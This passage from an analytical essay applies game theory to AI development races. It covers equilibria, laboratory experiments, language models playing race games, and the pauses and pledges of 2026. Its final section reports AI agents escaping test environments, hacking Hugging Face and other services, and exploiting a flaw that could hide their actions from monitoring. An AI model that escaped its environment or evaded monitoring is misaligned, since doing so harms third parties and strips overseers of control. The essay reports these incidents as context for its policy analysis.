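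A group may not have a consistent ranking of outcomes at all, even if each member does. Imagine a company whose board, investors and senior staff each have one vote on whether to race, pace or pause:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Race | Pace | Pause |
| Board | Pace | Pause | Race |
| Senior staff | Pause | Race | Pace |

The staff's ranking makes sense if they think that pacing gives up the lead without making anyone much safer. Two votes out of three favour racing over pacing, pacing over pausing, and pausing over racing, so the result depends on the order in which the company compares the options. If it first chooses between racing and pacing and then compares the winner with pausing, it pauses. If it first chooses between pacing and pausing and then compares the winner with racing, it races. A rival can't infer what the company "wants"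 from either result, so it can't work out the company's best response.

Control can also change hands during a conflict. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Anyone modeling OpenAI as a single player would have had to decide in advance whose preferences counted.

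Governments have a similar problem over longer periods. Jervis notes that leaders committed to the status quo can't bind their successors. Suppose a country is 95% confident in its rival's present leader but only 40% confident in a successor, and sees a 30% chance that the successor will take over before the agreement has served its purpose. Its overall confidence is about 79%, just below the 80% it needs at c = 20, so it races even though it trusts the leader it negotiated with.

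Internal interests can also push consistently in one direction. Jervis mentions that a military-industrial complex that values weapons for their own sake makes cooperation harder, while pressing needs at home make an arms race more costly. A single payoff can represent such pressures reasonably well if they are stable, but less well when the outcome depends on the balance between factions.

### Limited reasoning

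Players may also fail to reason as far as equilibrium requires. In level-k reasoning, a well-known alternative that Dale Stahl, Paul Wilson and Rosemarie Nagel developed in the mid-1990s, players choose their best action given oversimplified beliefs about each other. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Experimenters usually find that most people stop after a step or two.

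In the RAND game at c = 20, a level-1 country that expects its rival to choose at random accelerates, because racing is risk-dominant, and every higher level then accelerates too. But if level 0 means continuing an existing policy of restraint, every level above it chooses Baseline. The prediction therefore depends on what players regard as the obvious choice for an unthinking rival.

Play can differ much more from equilibrium when players can cut safety gradually. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.08, the equilibrium has a 90% chance of disaster. Suppose the teams choose their safety in steps of 0.01 and that a level-0 team takes full precautions. At level 1, the leader also takes full precautions, but the trailing team cuts its safety to 0.91, just enough to overtake and win, so the chance of disaster is 9%. If both teams reason at level 2, the leader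 anticipates this cut and drops to 0.98 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 2%. The chance is 11% at level 3 and 4% at level 4. The teams would need to reason at about level 90 to get near the equilibrium.

This is less reassuring if the teams can watch each other and adjust, because they could then reach the same equilibrium by cutting safety one step at a time, without any foresight. The result also depends on the starting point. If a level-1 team expects its rival to choose a safety level at random, with every level equally likely, the chance of disaster is 41%.

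Quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, makes the opposite change. Players have correct beliefs about how often the others choose each action, but they sometimes choose a worse action themselves. Costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the most common version, applied to the RAND game, a country chooses Baseline with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ(cp − 16))),

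where cp − 16 is the advantage of Baseline when the rival also chooses it with probability p. The parameter θ measures how sensitive choices are to payoffs. At θ = 0 the country chooses at random, and as θ grows its behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium. At θ = 0.1, it would pick an action that is 10 points worse about 27% of the time.

| Shared cost c | Nash equilibria without randomisation | Chance that each country chooses Baseline at θ = 0.1 |
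|---|---|---|
| 10 | mutual racing | 20% |
| 20 | mutual racing and mutual restraint | 25% |
| 30 | mutual racing and mutual restraint | 40% |
| 40 | mutual racing and mutual restraint | 87% |

At c = 10, Nash equilibrium predicts no restraint, while this model predicts that each country holds back a fifth of the time. At c = 20, errors are common enough that neither country can trust the other to hold back, so mutual restraint is no longer likely. If θ is 1, errors are rarer and the model again gives two stable predictions, with each country choosing Baseline either almost never or about 96% of the time.

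Researchers can estimate θ in a laboratory by watching many people play, but they have no such data for AGI. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any pattern of choices unless the analyst restricts how the errors are distributed. The model therefore makes a real prediction only once the analyst has set those restrictions and obtained θ from another source.

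Leaders may also differ from one another in ways that no single model captures. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online survey experiments, begun in 2019, about nuclear weapons in a hypothetical war with Iran. It found no general human approach to using them. Much depended on the context, how people thought and their personal quirks. It warns against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would follow one standard model of rationality. Survey respondents don't have a president's advisers or responsibilities, so the results are better evidence of variety among people than of what any particular leader would do.

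### In defence of equilibrium

An equilibrium can still be useful to someone who doesn't expect players to reach it. In the c = 10 game, a public forecast of mutual restraint would fail the announcement test, because any government that believed the forecast could get 66 by accelerating instead of 60 by showing restraint. Similarly, trust alone won't sustain a treaty if a signatory would gain by breaking it even when it expects everyone else to comply. A negotiator can check for this by comparing just two payoffs, without predicting the whole race.

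Such an agreement might still last for a while out of habit, error or good faith. If the payoffs are roughly right, the equilibrium test shows where it needs inspections, penalties or compensation. A mistake about whether accelerating alone is worth 66 or 56 would reverse the answer, so evidence about payoffs matters as much here as for a forecast.

Equilibrium analysis can also show the direction in which a change in incentives shifts behaviour. Jervis identified five influences on cooperation between states, from greater trust to a higher cost of mutual defection, and Askell and colleagues later listed the same five for AI companies. In the table above, raising the shared cost from 20 to 40 doesn't change the list of Nash equilibria without randomisation, but it makes restraint much more likely among players who make mistakes, which is the direction the shrinking basin of racing suggests.

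Some of these predictions are not obvious without a model. Jervis discusses a proposed "safety net" for white Rhodesians in the 1970s, which would have guaranteed fair payment for their property if they left the country. The guarantee might have led more of them to stay, even though it looks like an incentive to leave. If people were willing to stay as long as most others did, but feared being among the last to sell, the guarantee would have removed their reason to hurry to leave.

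The same reasoning suggests that an AI developer would be more willing to hold back if it could survive being cheated. According to Jervis, a state in that position can wait to see what its rival does instead of defecting out of fear. But he adds that if a state becomes secure by growing more powerful than the others, it may also be able to exploit them, and they will have more reason to arm. A country that protected itself against a rival's AI breakthrough by building the strongest AI might feel better able to slow down, but it might also give its rival a reason to speed up.

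## What people and language models do in experimental games

When a government does something that an equilibrium didn't predict, the analyst may have misjudged the government's payoffs, or the government may not have played the equilibrium for its actual payoffs. Laboratory experiments make it easier to tell which, because the experimenter sets the cash payoffs. Participants may still care about things other than money, such as fairness or beating the other person.

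### Three general results

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount of money within a fixed range. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but the player who claimed less also gets a bonus of R, and the other pays a penalty of R. If both claim the same amount above the minimum, either could gain by claiming slightly less. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to claim the minimum, whether R is large or small.

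In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had people play this game with claims between 180 and 300 cents. When R was 180 cents, close to 80% claimed the minimum, and the average claim was 201 cents. When R was 5 cents, about 80% claimed the maximum, and the average was 280 cents. In an earlier experiment, students played repeatedly against changing partners and still claimed less when R was higher in the last five rounds, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

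In Armstrong and colleagues' race, two equally capable teams also undercut each other until, in equilibrium, neither takes any precautions, however weak their enmity. Goeree and Holt's results suggest that people would behave this way if they strongly minded losing, but mostly wouldn't if they hardly minded who won. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, so it doesn't predict this difference.

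The second result comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), in which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil asked each member of a group to choose a number from 1 to 7. A player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number anyone chose, minus 10 cents times their own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and nobody can gain by choosing less than the rest.

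In groups of 14 to 16 people, 31% chose 7 in the first round and only 2% chose 1. But from the fourth round on, the lowest number in every group was 1, and by the tenth round 72% of players chose 1. In contrast, most pairs who stayed together reached 7.

Raising one's number by one step is worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that everyone else will choose a number at least as high. A player with one partner therefore needs to be 50% sure of that partner, while a player with 15 others who choose independently needs to be about 95% sure of each. Players in pairs could also teach each other more easily, since one who kept choosing 7 made up half the group. An agreement to hold back AI has the same weakness if any single project could cause a disaster. The large groups failed even though players gained nothing by cheating, so a pause among many developers could collapse even if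 none of them wants to win the race.

The third result comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled data from many experiments in which each round leads to another with a fixed probability δ. They found that a δ high enough to make cooperation an equilibrium isn't enough to make most people cooperate. The size of the basin of attraction of "always defect", measured against grim trigger, predicts cooperation better. This size is the highest probability of meeting a grim-trigger player at which always defecting is still the better choice.

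An experiment they published in 2011 illustrates the difference. In the treatments where mutual cooperation paid 40 points, mutual defection paid 25, defecting on a cooperator paid 50, and cooperating with a defector paid 12. When δ was one half, cooperation was an equilibrium, but the basin of "always defect" was 0.72, and cooperation stayed low as participants gained experience. When δ was three quarters, the basin was only 0.27, and cooperation rose. Across the whole experiment, some treatments with a basin below one half still didn't reach high cooperation.

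In the repeated RAND game with a shared cost of 10, restraint under grim trigger is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.375, and the basin of "always accelerate" is 1.6(1 − δ). At δ = 0.4, a country would have to be 96% sure that its rival was following grim trigger before doing the same. The required confidence falls below 50% only when δ exceeds about 0.69, and it is 16% at δ = 0.9. If states resemble laboratory participants in this respect, an agreement that barely meets the equilibrium condition will probably fail.

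### An AI race in the laboratory

None of these games was about AI. Fernández Domingos and Han framed theirs as a technology race and recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each participant played a company racing against one other person's company. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe moved it 1.5.

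Choosing Unsafe also earned more points immediately. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, which the two split if they were tied.

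Only a player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Each pair played with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main regressions include 338. They preregistered the prediction that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. The data also didn't support their other preregistered hypotheses, that a participant's general taste for risk, measured before the race by a choice among gambles, would be related to Unsafe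 play.

The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that behaviour differed from their model's predictions. Participants in this treatment chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, more than in either of the other treatments, though the differences were barely statistically significant. However, they collected these data months later, and 69% of this group were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between treatments were no longer statistically significant.

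Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in what they label exploratory work. The clearest was that people tended to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. In one regression, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The effect was weaker in the type of regression they had registered in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). That regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, so part of the apparent response to the rival may reflect both players having become reckless together.

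The evidence is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each extra step of lead. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the participant's first-round choice. But after a participant's own Unsafe move, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again rose slightly with the size of the lead. Unsafe moves put people ahead, so the leaders include many who would have chosen Unsafe anyway, and winners did choose it more often than losers. The experiment didn't assign anyone to be behind, so it can't cleanly separate fear of losing from habit.

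These patterns also leave most behaviour unexplained. Including a participant's rival, position and background made the regressions fit individual choices only slightly better. Fernández Domingos and Han regard this as normal for repeated yes-or-no decisions.

### What theory predicted for this race

The experiment can test the theory because its payoffs are known. Suppose first that each player always chooses Safe or always chooses Unsafe. Using the average length of nine rounds, Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that two Safe players expect 59 points each and two Unsafe players expect 68(1 − r) each, where r is the maximum risk. If one is Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player gets 5.4 and the Unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − r).

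When r is below about 0.515, racing is the only equilibrium. Between 0.515 and 0.921, mutual safety and mutual racing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above 0.921, mutual safety is the only equilibrium. The 10% treatment falls in the first range, and the 60% and 90% treatments fall in the second. If behavior depended only on which equilibria exist, we would expect no difference between the 60% and 90% treatments.

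The basins are very different, however. Fernández Domingos and Han don't calculate them for this two-strategy game, so the next figures are additional arithmetic based on their payoffs. At 60% risk, Safe pays 10.4 points more than Unsafe against a Safe rival and 21.8 less against an Unsafe one. It is the better choice only if the rival will be Safe with probability of at least

21.8/(21.8 + 10.4) ≈ 0.68.

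At 90% risk, playing Safe gives a payoff 46.8 higher than playing Unsafe if the rival plays Safe, and only 1.4 lower if the rival plays Unsafe, so the probability of a Safe rival needed to make Safe the better choice drops to about 0.03.

| Maximum risk | Equilibria between the two strategies | Confidence in the rival needed to play Safe | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | racing only | no confidence is enough | 64.0% |
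| 60% | racing and safety | 0.68 | 55.8% |
| 90% | racing and safety | 0.03 | 56.4% |

Judging by basin size, many more people should have played Safe at 90% than at 60%. The reported test results imply a margin of error of about six percentage points on the difference between these treatments, or somewhat more because members of a pair influence each other. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but a shift as large as predicted should have been obvious. Theory also fits poorly at 10%, where people chose Safe more than a third of the time even though Unsafe was the better strategy against either kind of rival.

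Real participants could mix Safe and Unsafe moves, so this isn't a fair test of basins in general. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race, that move carries one-ninth of the maximum setback risk, which is 6.7% when the maximum is 60% and 10% when it is 90%. It is worth about 103 points in the 60% treatment and 99 in the 90% treatment, compared with 59 for staying Safe. The incentive to make one Unsafe move was therefore almost as strong at 90% as at 60%. This may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference, although the experiment can't confirm it.

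Fernández Domingos and Han allow for such behaviour by adding two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting Safe and the other starting Unsafe. With these added, always choosing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three treatments. At 10% and 60%, both players start Unsafe in every equilibrium and stay Unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start Safe and copy each other, which keeps them Safe. The extended model therefore also predicts a large difference that didn't appear. However, 60% is very close to the point where its prediction switches, so a small error in the model could change the prediction there.

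Their evolutionary version does reproduce the modest differences between treatments, but only when its players respond very weakly to payoffs. At the best-fitting setting, a player copies a strategy that earns 50 points more than their own with probability 62%, compared with 50% for a strategy that earns the same. Noise can account for these data, as it can in quantal response models, but a model that depends so much on noise is little help in predicting what would happen in another race.

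Inexperience is another possible explanation. Participants in the AI race experiment had to pass a comprehension test, but each played only one race. Dal Bó and Fréchette's participants played the repeated game many times, and the basin's influence became clearer as they learned. The lack of practice makes the AI race experiment a weaker test of where learning leads, but it also makes the experiment more relevant to the first race to AGI, in which nobody will have had any practice either.

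### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the same game. Each model played against copies of itself, in 60 player positions, and a program kept the score. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%.

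The models also responded differently to risk. The table gives Unsafe rates for five of them, each based on ten races per risk level. The human rates exclude the first round.

| Maximum risk | People | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 12.3% | 57.7% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 15.1% | 49.6% | 70.8% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
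| 90% | 56.4% | 14.5% | 56.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 69.9% |

The Gemini models chose Safe more often as the risk rose, as theory predicts, but their choices shifted much more gradually than the equilibria do. GPT-5-nano was cautious even at 10% risk, where Unsafe is the dominant strategy in the simple version of the game. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk, which is roughly what two players would do if each trusted the other to choose whichever equilibrium was better for both. Two copies of a model may coordinate this way more easily than two strangers would, since whatever leads one copy to play Safe will probably affect the other the same way.

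People and models with similar average rates can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano's rate was within two points of the human one. But when Pham and colleagues trained classifiers to predict choices from the state of the race, the rival's last move supplied 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Both classifiers were barely better than chance, so these percentages describe weak patterns. People and models differed more clearly in how varied their play was. The researchers grouped players' records of the first five rounds by similarity and found eleven common patterns, though 13% of the records, including 52% of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People showed all eleven patterns, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly safe ones.

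Pham and colleagues gave language models prompts that described the company's executive at one of six levels of appetite for risk. Moving from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of Unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no correlation with Unsafe play. One sentence in a prompt can therefore affect a model's play more than the payoffs do, which makes it hard to generalize about how a given model would behave in a race.

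The number of competitors had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 83% and 87%. These were small pilots, and adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so they can't settle the disagreement among theorists over whether a more crowded race is more dangerous.

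It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues published a full audit of only one model, the older and smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The model recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 16.7% of the time. When the researchers gave it a card with the relevant arithmetic for each round, its Unsafe rate rose from 52.0% to 60.8%. The newer models may do much better, but we can't conclude that just because their moves look sensible.

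### The same dilemma as a story and as numbers

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of tests, *GT-HARMBENCH*, that covers many situations instead of one game. They used GPT-5.1 to turn some entries in a catalogue of more than 1,600 AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the structure of a standard two-player game. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister and a rival must each choose whether to limit lethal autonomous weapons or accelerate their deployment. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit the weapons.

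Fifteen models, again playing against themselves, reached the best joint outcome 61% of the time on average. The average was 47% in the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% in the stag hunts, and the rates differed greatly between models.

| Model | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas | Cooperation in stag hunts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
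| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

Equilibrium analysis predicts that cooperation should be easier in a stag hunt, where it is stable, than in a prisoner's dilemma, where it isn't. Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour fits this prediction well. But five of the 15 models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2, cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemmas. They may have been responding to the moral content of the stories, or they may have treated the cautious option as right when a rival might exploit it but as an unnecessary gamble when a safe alternative was available. We can't tell which from the cooperation rates alone. Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the figures show a range of behaviour, not how each company's current models behave.

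How the researchers presented a game mattered at least as much as its structure. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from the 490 prisoner's dilemmas and showed only the payoffs, the models chose the Nash equilibrium about 91% of the time on average. Keeping the story but adding explicit payoffs had a smaller effect in the same direction. It raised equilibrium play by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the rate of the best joint outcome by 10.6 points in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which both players do worst if neither gives way.

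This result matters most if officials ask language models for strategic advice. The same model could give opposite recommendations to an official who describes a rivalry in words and one who enters it as a payoff table. Models mostly recommend racing when given the table, which leaves out everything its author didn't think to include in the payoffs, even though it might look like the more rigorous way to ask.

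Cobben and colleagues also tried five changes to the games on six models. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each player, which raised the rate of the best joint outcome by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 points overall, and they backfired in Chicken, where models often pressed on when told that the other side would give way. The rate at which neither side gave way rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with non-binding messages. Armstrong and colleagues' race becomes a game of Chicken if either team can withdraw, so a promise to hold back could encourage a rival to race, even though it would be reassuring in a stag hunt.

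### From participants to states and companies

The prize in Fernández Domingos and Han's race was £2. Participants received another £2 for taking part, and their total bonus could not exceed £5. Someone who misjudged the risk lost a few pounds, so the experiment can't show how a president or chief executive would weigh a prize worth trillions against a chance of killing everyone. The 56% rate of Unsafe play can't be used to estimate how often real developers would play Unsafe, and neither can the rates for language models.

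Such experiments are more useful for testing claims that are supposed to hold for any players with given payoffs. If people often hold back when racing is dominant, a payoff table alone doesn't show that racing is inevitable. And if large groups end up in the worst equilibrium even when everyone prefers the best, common interest isn't enough to guarantee restraint. States might still behave differently from students, but anyone who claims they do needs a reason beyond the equilibrium itself, such as better advice, higher stakes or pressure from competitors.

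Some of those reasons point towards more racing. Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed many experiments in *Beyond the Group Mind* (2003) and found that groups generally compete more with each other than individuals do. Cabinets and company boards are groups, so results from individuals may overstate how much restraint to expect. But states and companies can also negotiate, inspect each other and sign contracts, while participants in the AI race experiment could only watch each other's moves.

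Experiments also cast doubt on game theory's account of which threats are credible. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny, so in the subgame-perfect equilibrium the proposer keeps almost everything. But in experiments the most common proposal is an even split, and proposers who ask for two thirds or more risk rejection. A government might similarly sabotage a rival's bid for dominance even when the attack was likely to harm the government more than it helped. That willingness would make deterrence stronger than the payoffs imply, but it would also make a failure of deterrence more destructive.

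The AI race game also differs from the feared catastrophe in that only a winner can suffer a setback, so falling behind protects a player. At 90% risk in a nine-round race, a player who starts Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and keeps about 16.6 points, while being Unsafe from the start and tying is worth only 6.8. Coming second would not protect a developer if the winner lost control of a superintelligence. An experiment in which one player's Unsafe choices could wipe out both players' earnings would more closely test the argument that shared danger can make mutual restraint stable.

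## The developers' pauses and pledges of 2026

In 2026, the companies building the most advanced AI faced a real version of the choice in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. OpenAI twice halted part of its training, the heads of several companies called for a joint slowdown, and the United States and China agreed to talk about the risks. The four views lead to different expectations about such conduct.

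| View | Slowing down alone | Slowing down together | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing is the only stable outcome | Not if it costs a real chance of being first | Only if somebody can enforce it | Developers break them when it pays |
| Restraint is stable too | Only if rivals are likely to follow | Yes, if each trusts the others enough | Developers keep them while that trust lasts |
| Threats can stabilise restraint | Only to avoid retaliation | Yes, if rivals would see a breach in time to punish it | Developers keep them while the threat is credible |
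| Equilibrium is a poor forecast | Possible, depending on incidents, staff and leaders | Possible, for the same reasons | They may depend on who is in charge |

The third view is mostly about states, since companies can't openly threaten each other's data centres. The fourth rules out almost nothing, so no record could refute it and it is of little use to a forecaster.

### From February to August

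Anthropic had promised to slow or stop its own AI development if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. It dropped that promise in February, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a list of the company's departures from caution by a critic, Nathan Calvin, which includes this change.

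In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, only a team with a large lead takes full precautions. A company that follows such a rule will race whenever the contest is close, as the first view predicts. But distrust also leads to racing in a stag hunt, so we can't tell from the change which game Anthropic thought it was in.

On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

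The signatories wanted the means to slow down in case that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest" (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), though signing it didn't oblige anyone to slow down.

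Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had already slowed down on its own. In July, a swarm of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then found preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have cyber capabilities that the company's safety framework classed as critical.

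OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, as were a significant number of other research workloads. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

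Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued, however. Pachocki told reporters there was an "incredible feeling of urgency to advance", and to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had paused to make its research safer to continue, and had not offered to stay paused if its rivals paused too.

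### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic before his stock options vested, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* reports that Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views. Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its most advanced models.

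Amodei proposed three steps, which Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* summarises. Companies would first let in independent evaluators, then coordinate safety standards within democratic countries, and governments would eventually reach global agreements. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but did not commit to slowing down alone. The evaluators would have "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) and would check whether the company kept its safety commitments.

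In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI, including xAI's Elon Musk, agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin doesn't list Meta, although some of its employees had signed the July statement. Any agreement among the others would have to allow for a competitor that stayed outside it.

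President Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. His administration has encouraged AI developers to police themselves, and at the end of September, companies including Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for a slower race, but according to Calvin's list, the company commented after the accord that "you can't do safety from second place", which is a clear argument for racing.

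Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after Amodei's essay. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated in the accompanying document that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of at least 1.5. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The release did not break a promise, because Amodei had proposed that companies slow down together.

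In the same month, the Chinese and American governments announced their own agreement, to hold a dialogue on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue was due to meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly the same, except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called it AI. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and neither sets a limit on development.

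### A pause that ended before anyone outside heard

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause.

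OpenAI announced this on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. If a rival had promised to hold back for as long as OpenAI did, and had relied on public statements, it would have waited 22 days after OpenAI restarted, twice as long as the pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a lag of this kind can be enough to end mutual restraint.

METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, said on October 22 that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

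### How fast Anthropic was moving

METR also spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, at least on well-specified tasks. Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had in the previous two, by METR's estimate, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and its researchers thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing AI research.

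This finding doesn't show that Anthropic ignored Amodei's essay, because METR compared periods of many months and the essay appeared near the end of the last one. The company could have slowed down in late September without changing the estimate much. But the finding does show that the head of a company can call for a slower race while his own company is speeding up, so such calls may not predict a slowdown.

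According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found informative and explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would have given others a roadmap for going faster. A company would have made these redactions whether it was worried about catastrophe or about market share.

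McCandlish added that METR's review had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it. The review is therefore evidence that Anthropic was willing to give outsiders deep access, but it doesn't show that the company had kept its promise to install permanent evaluators.

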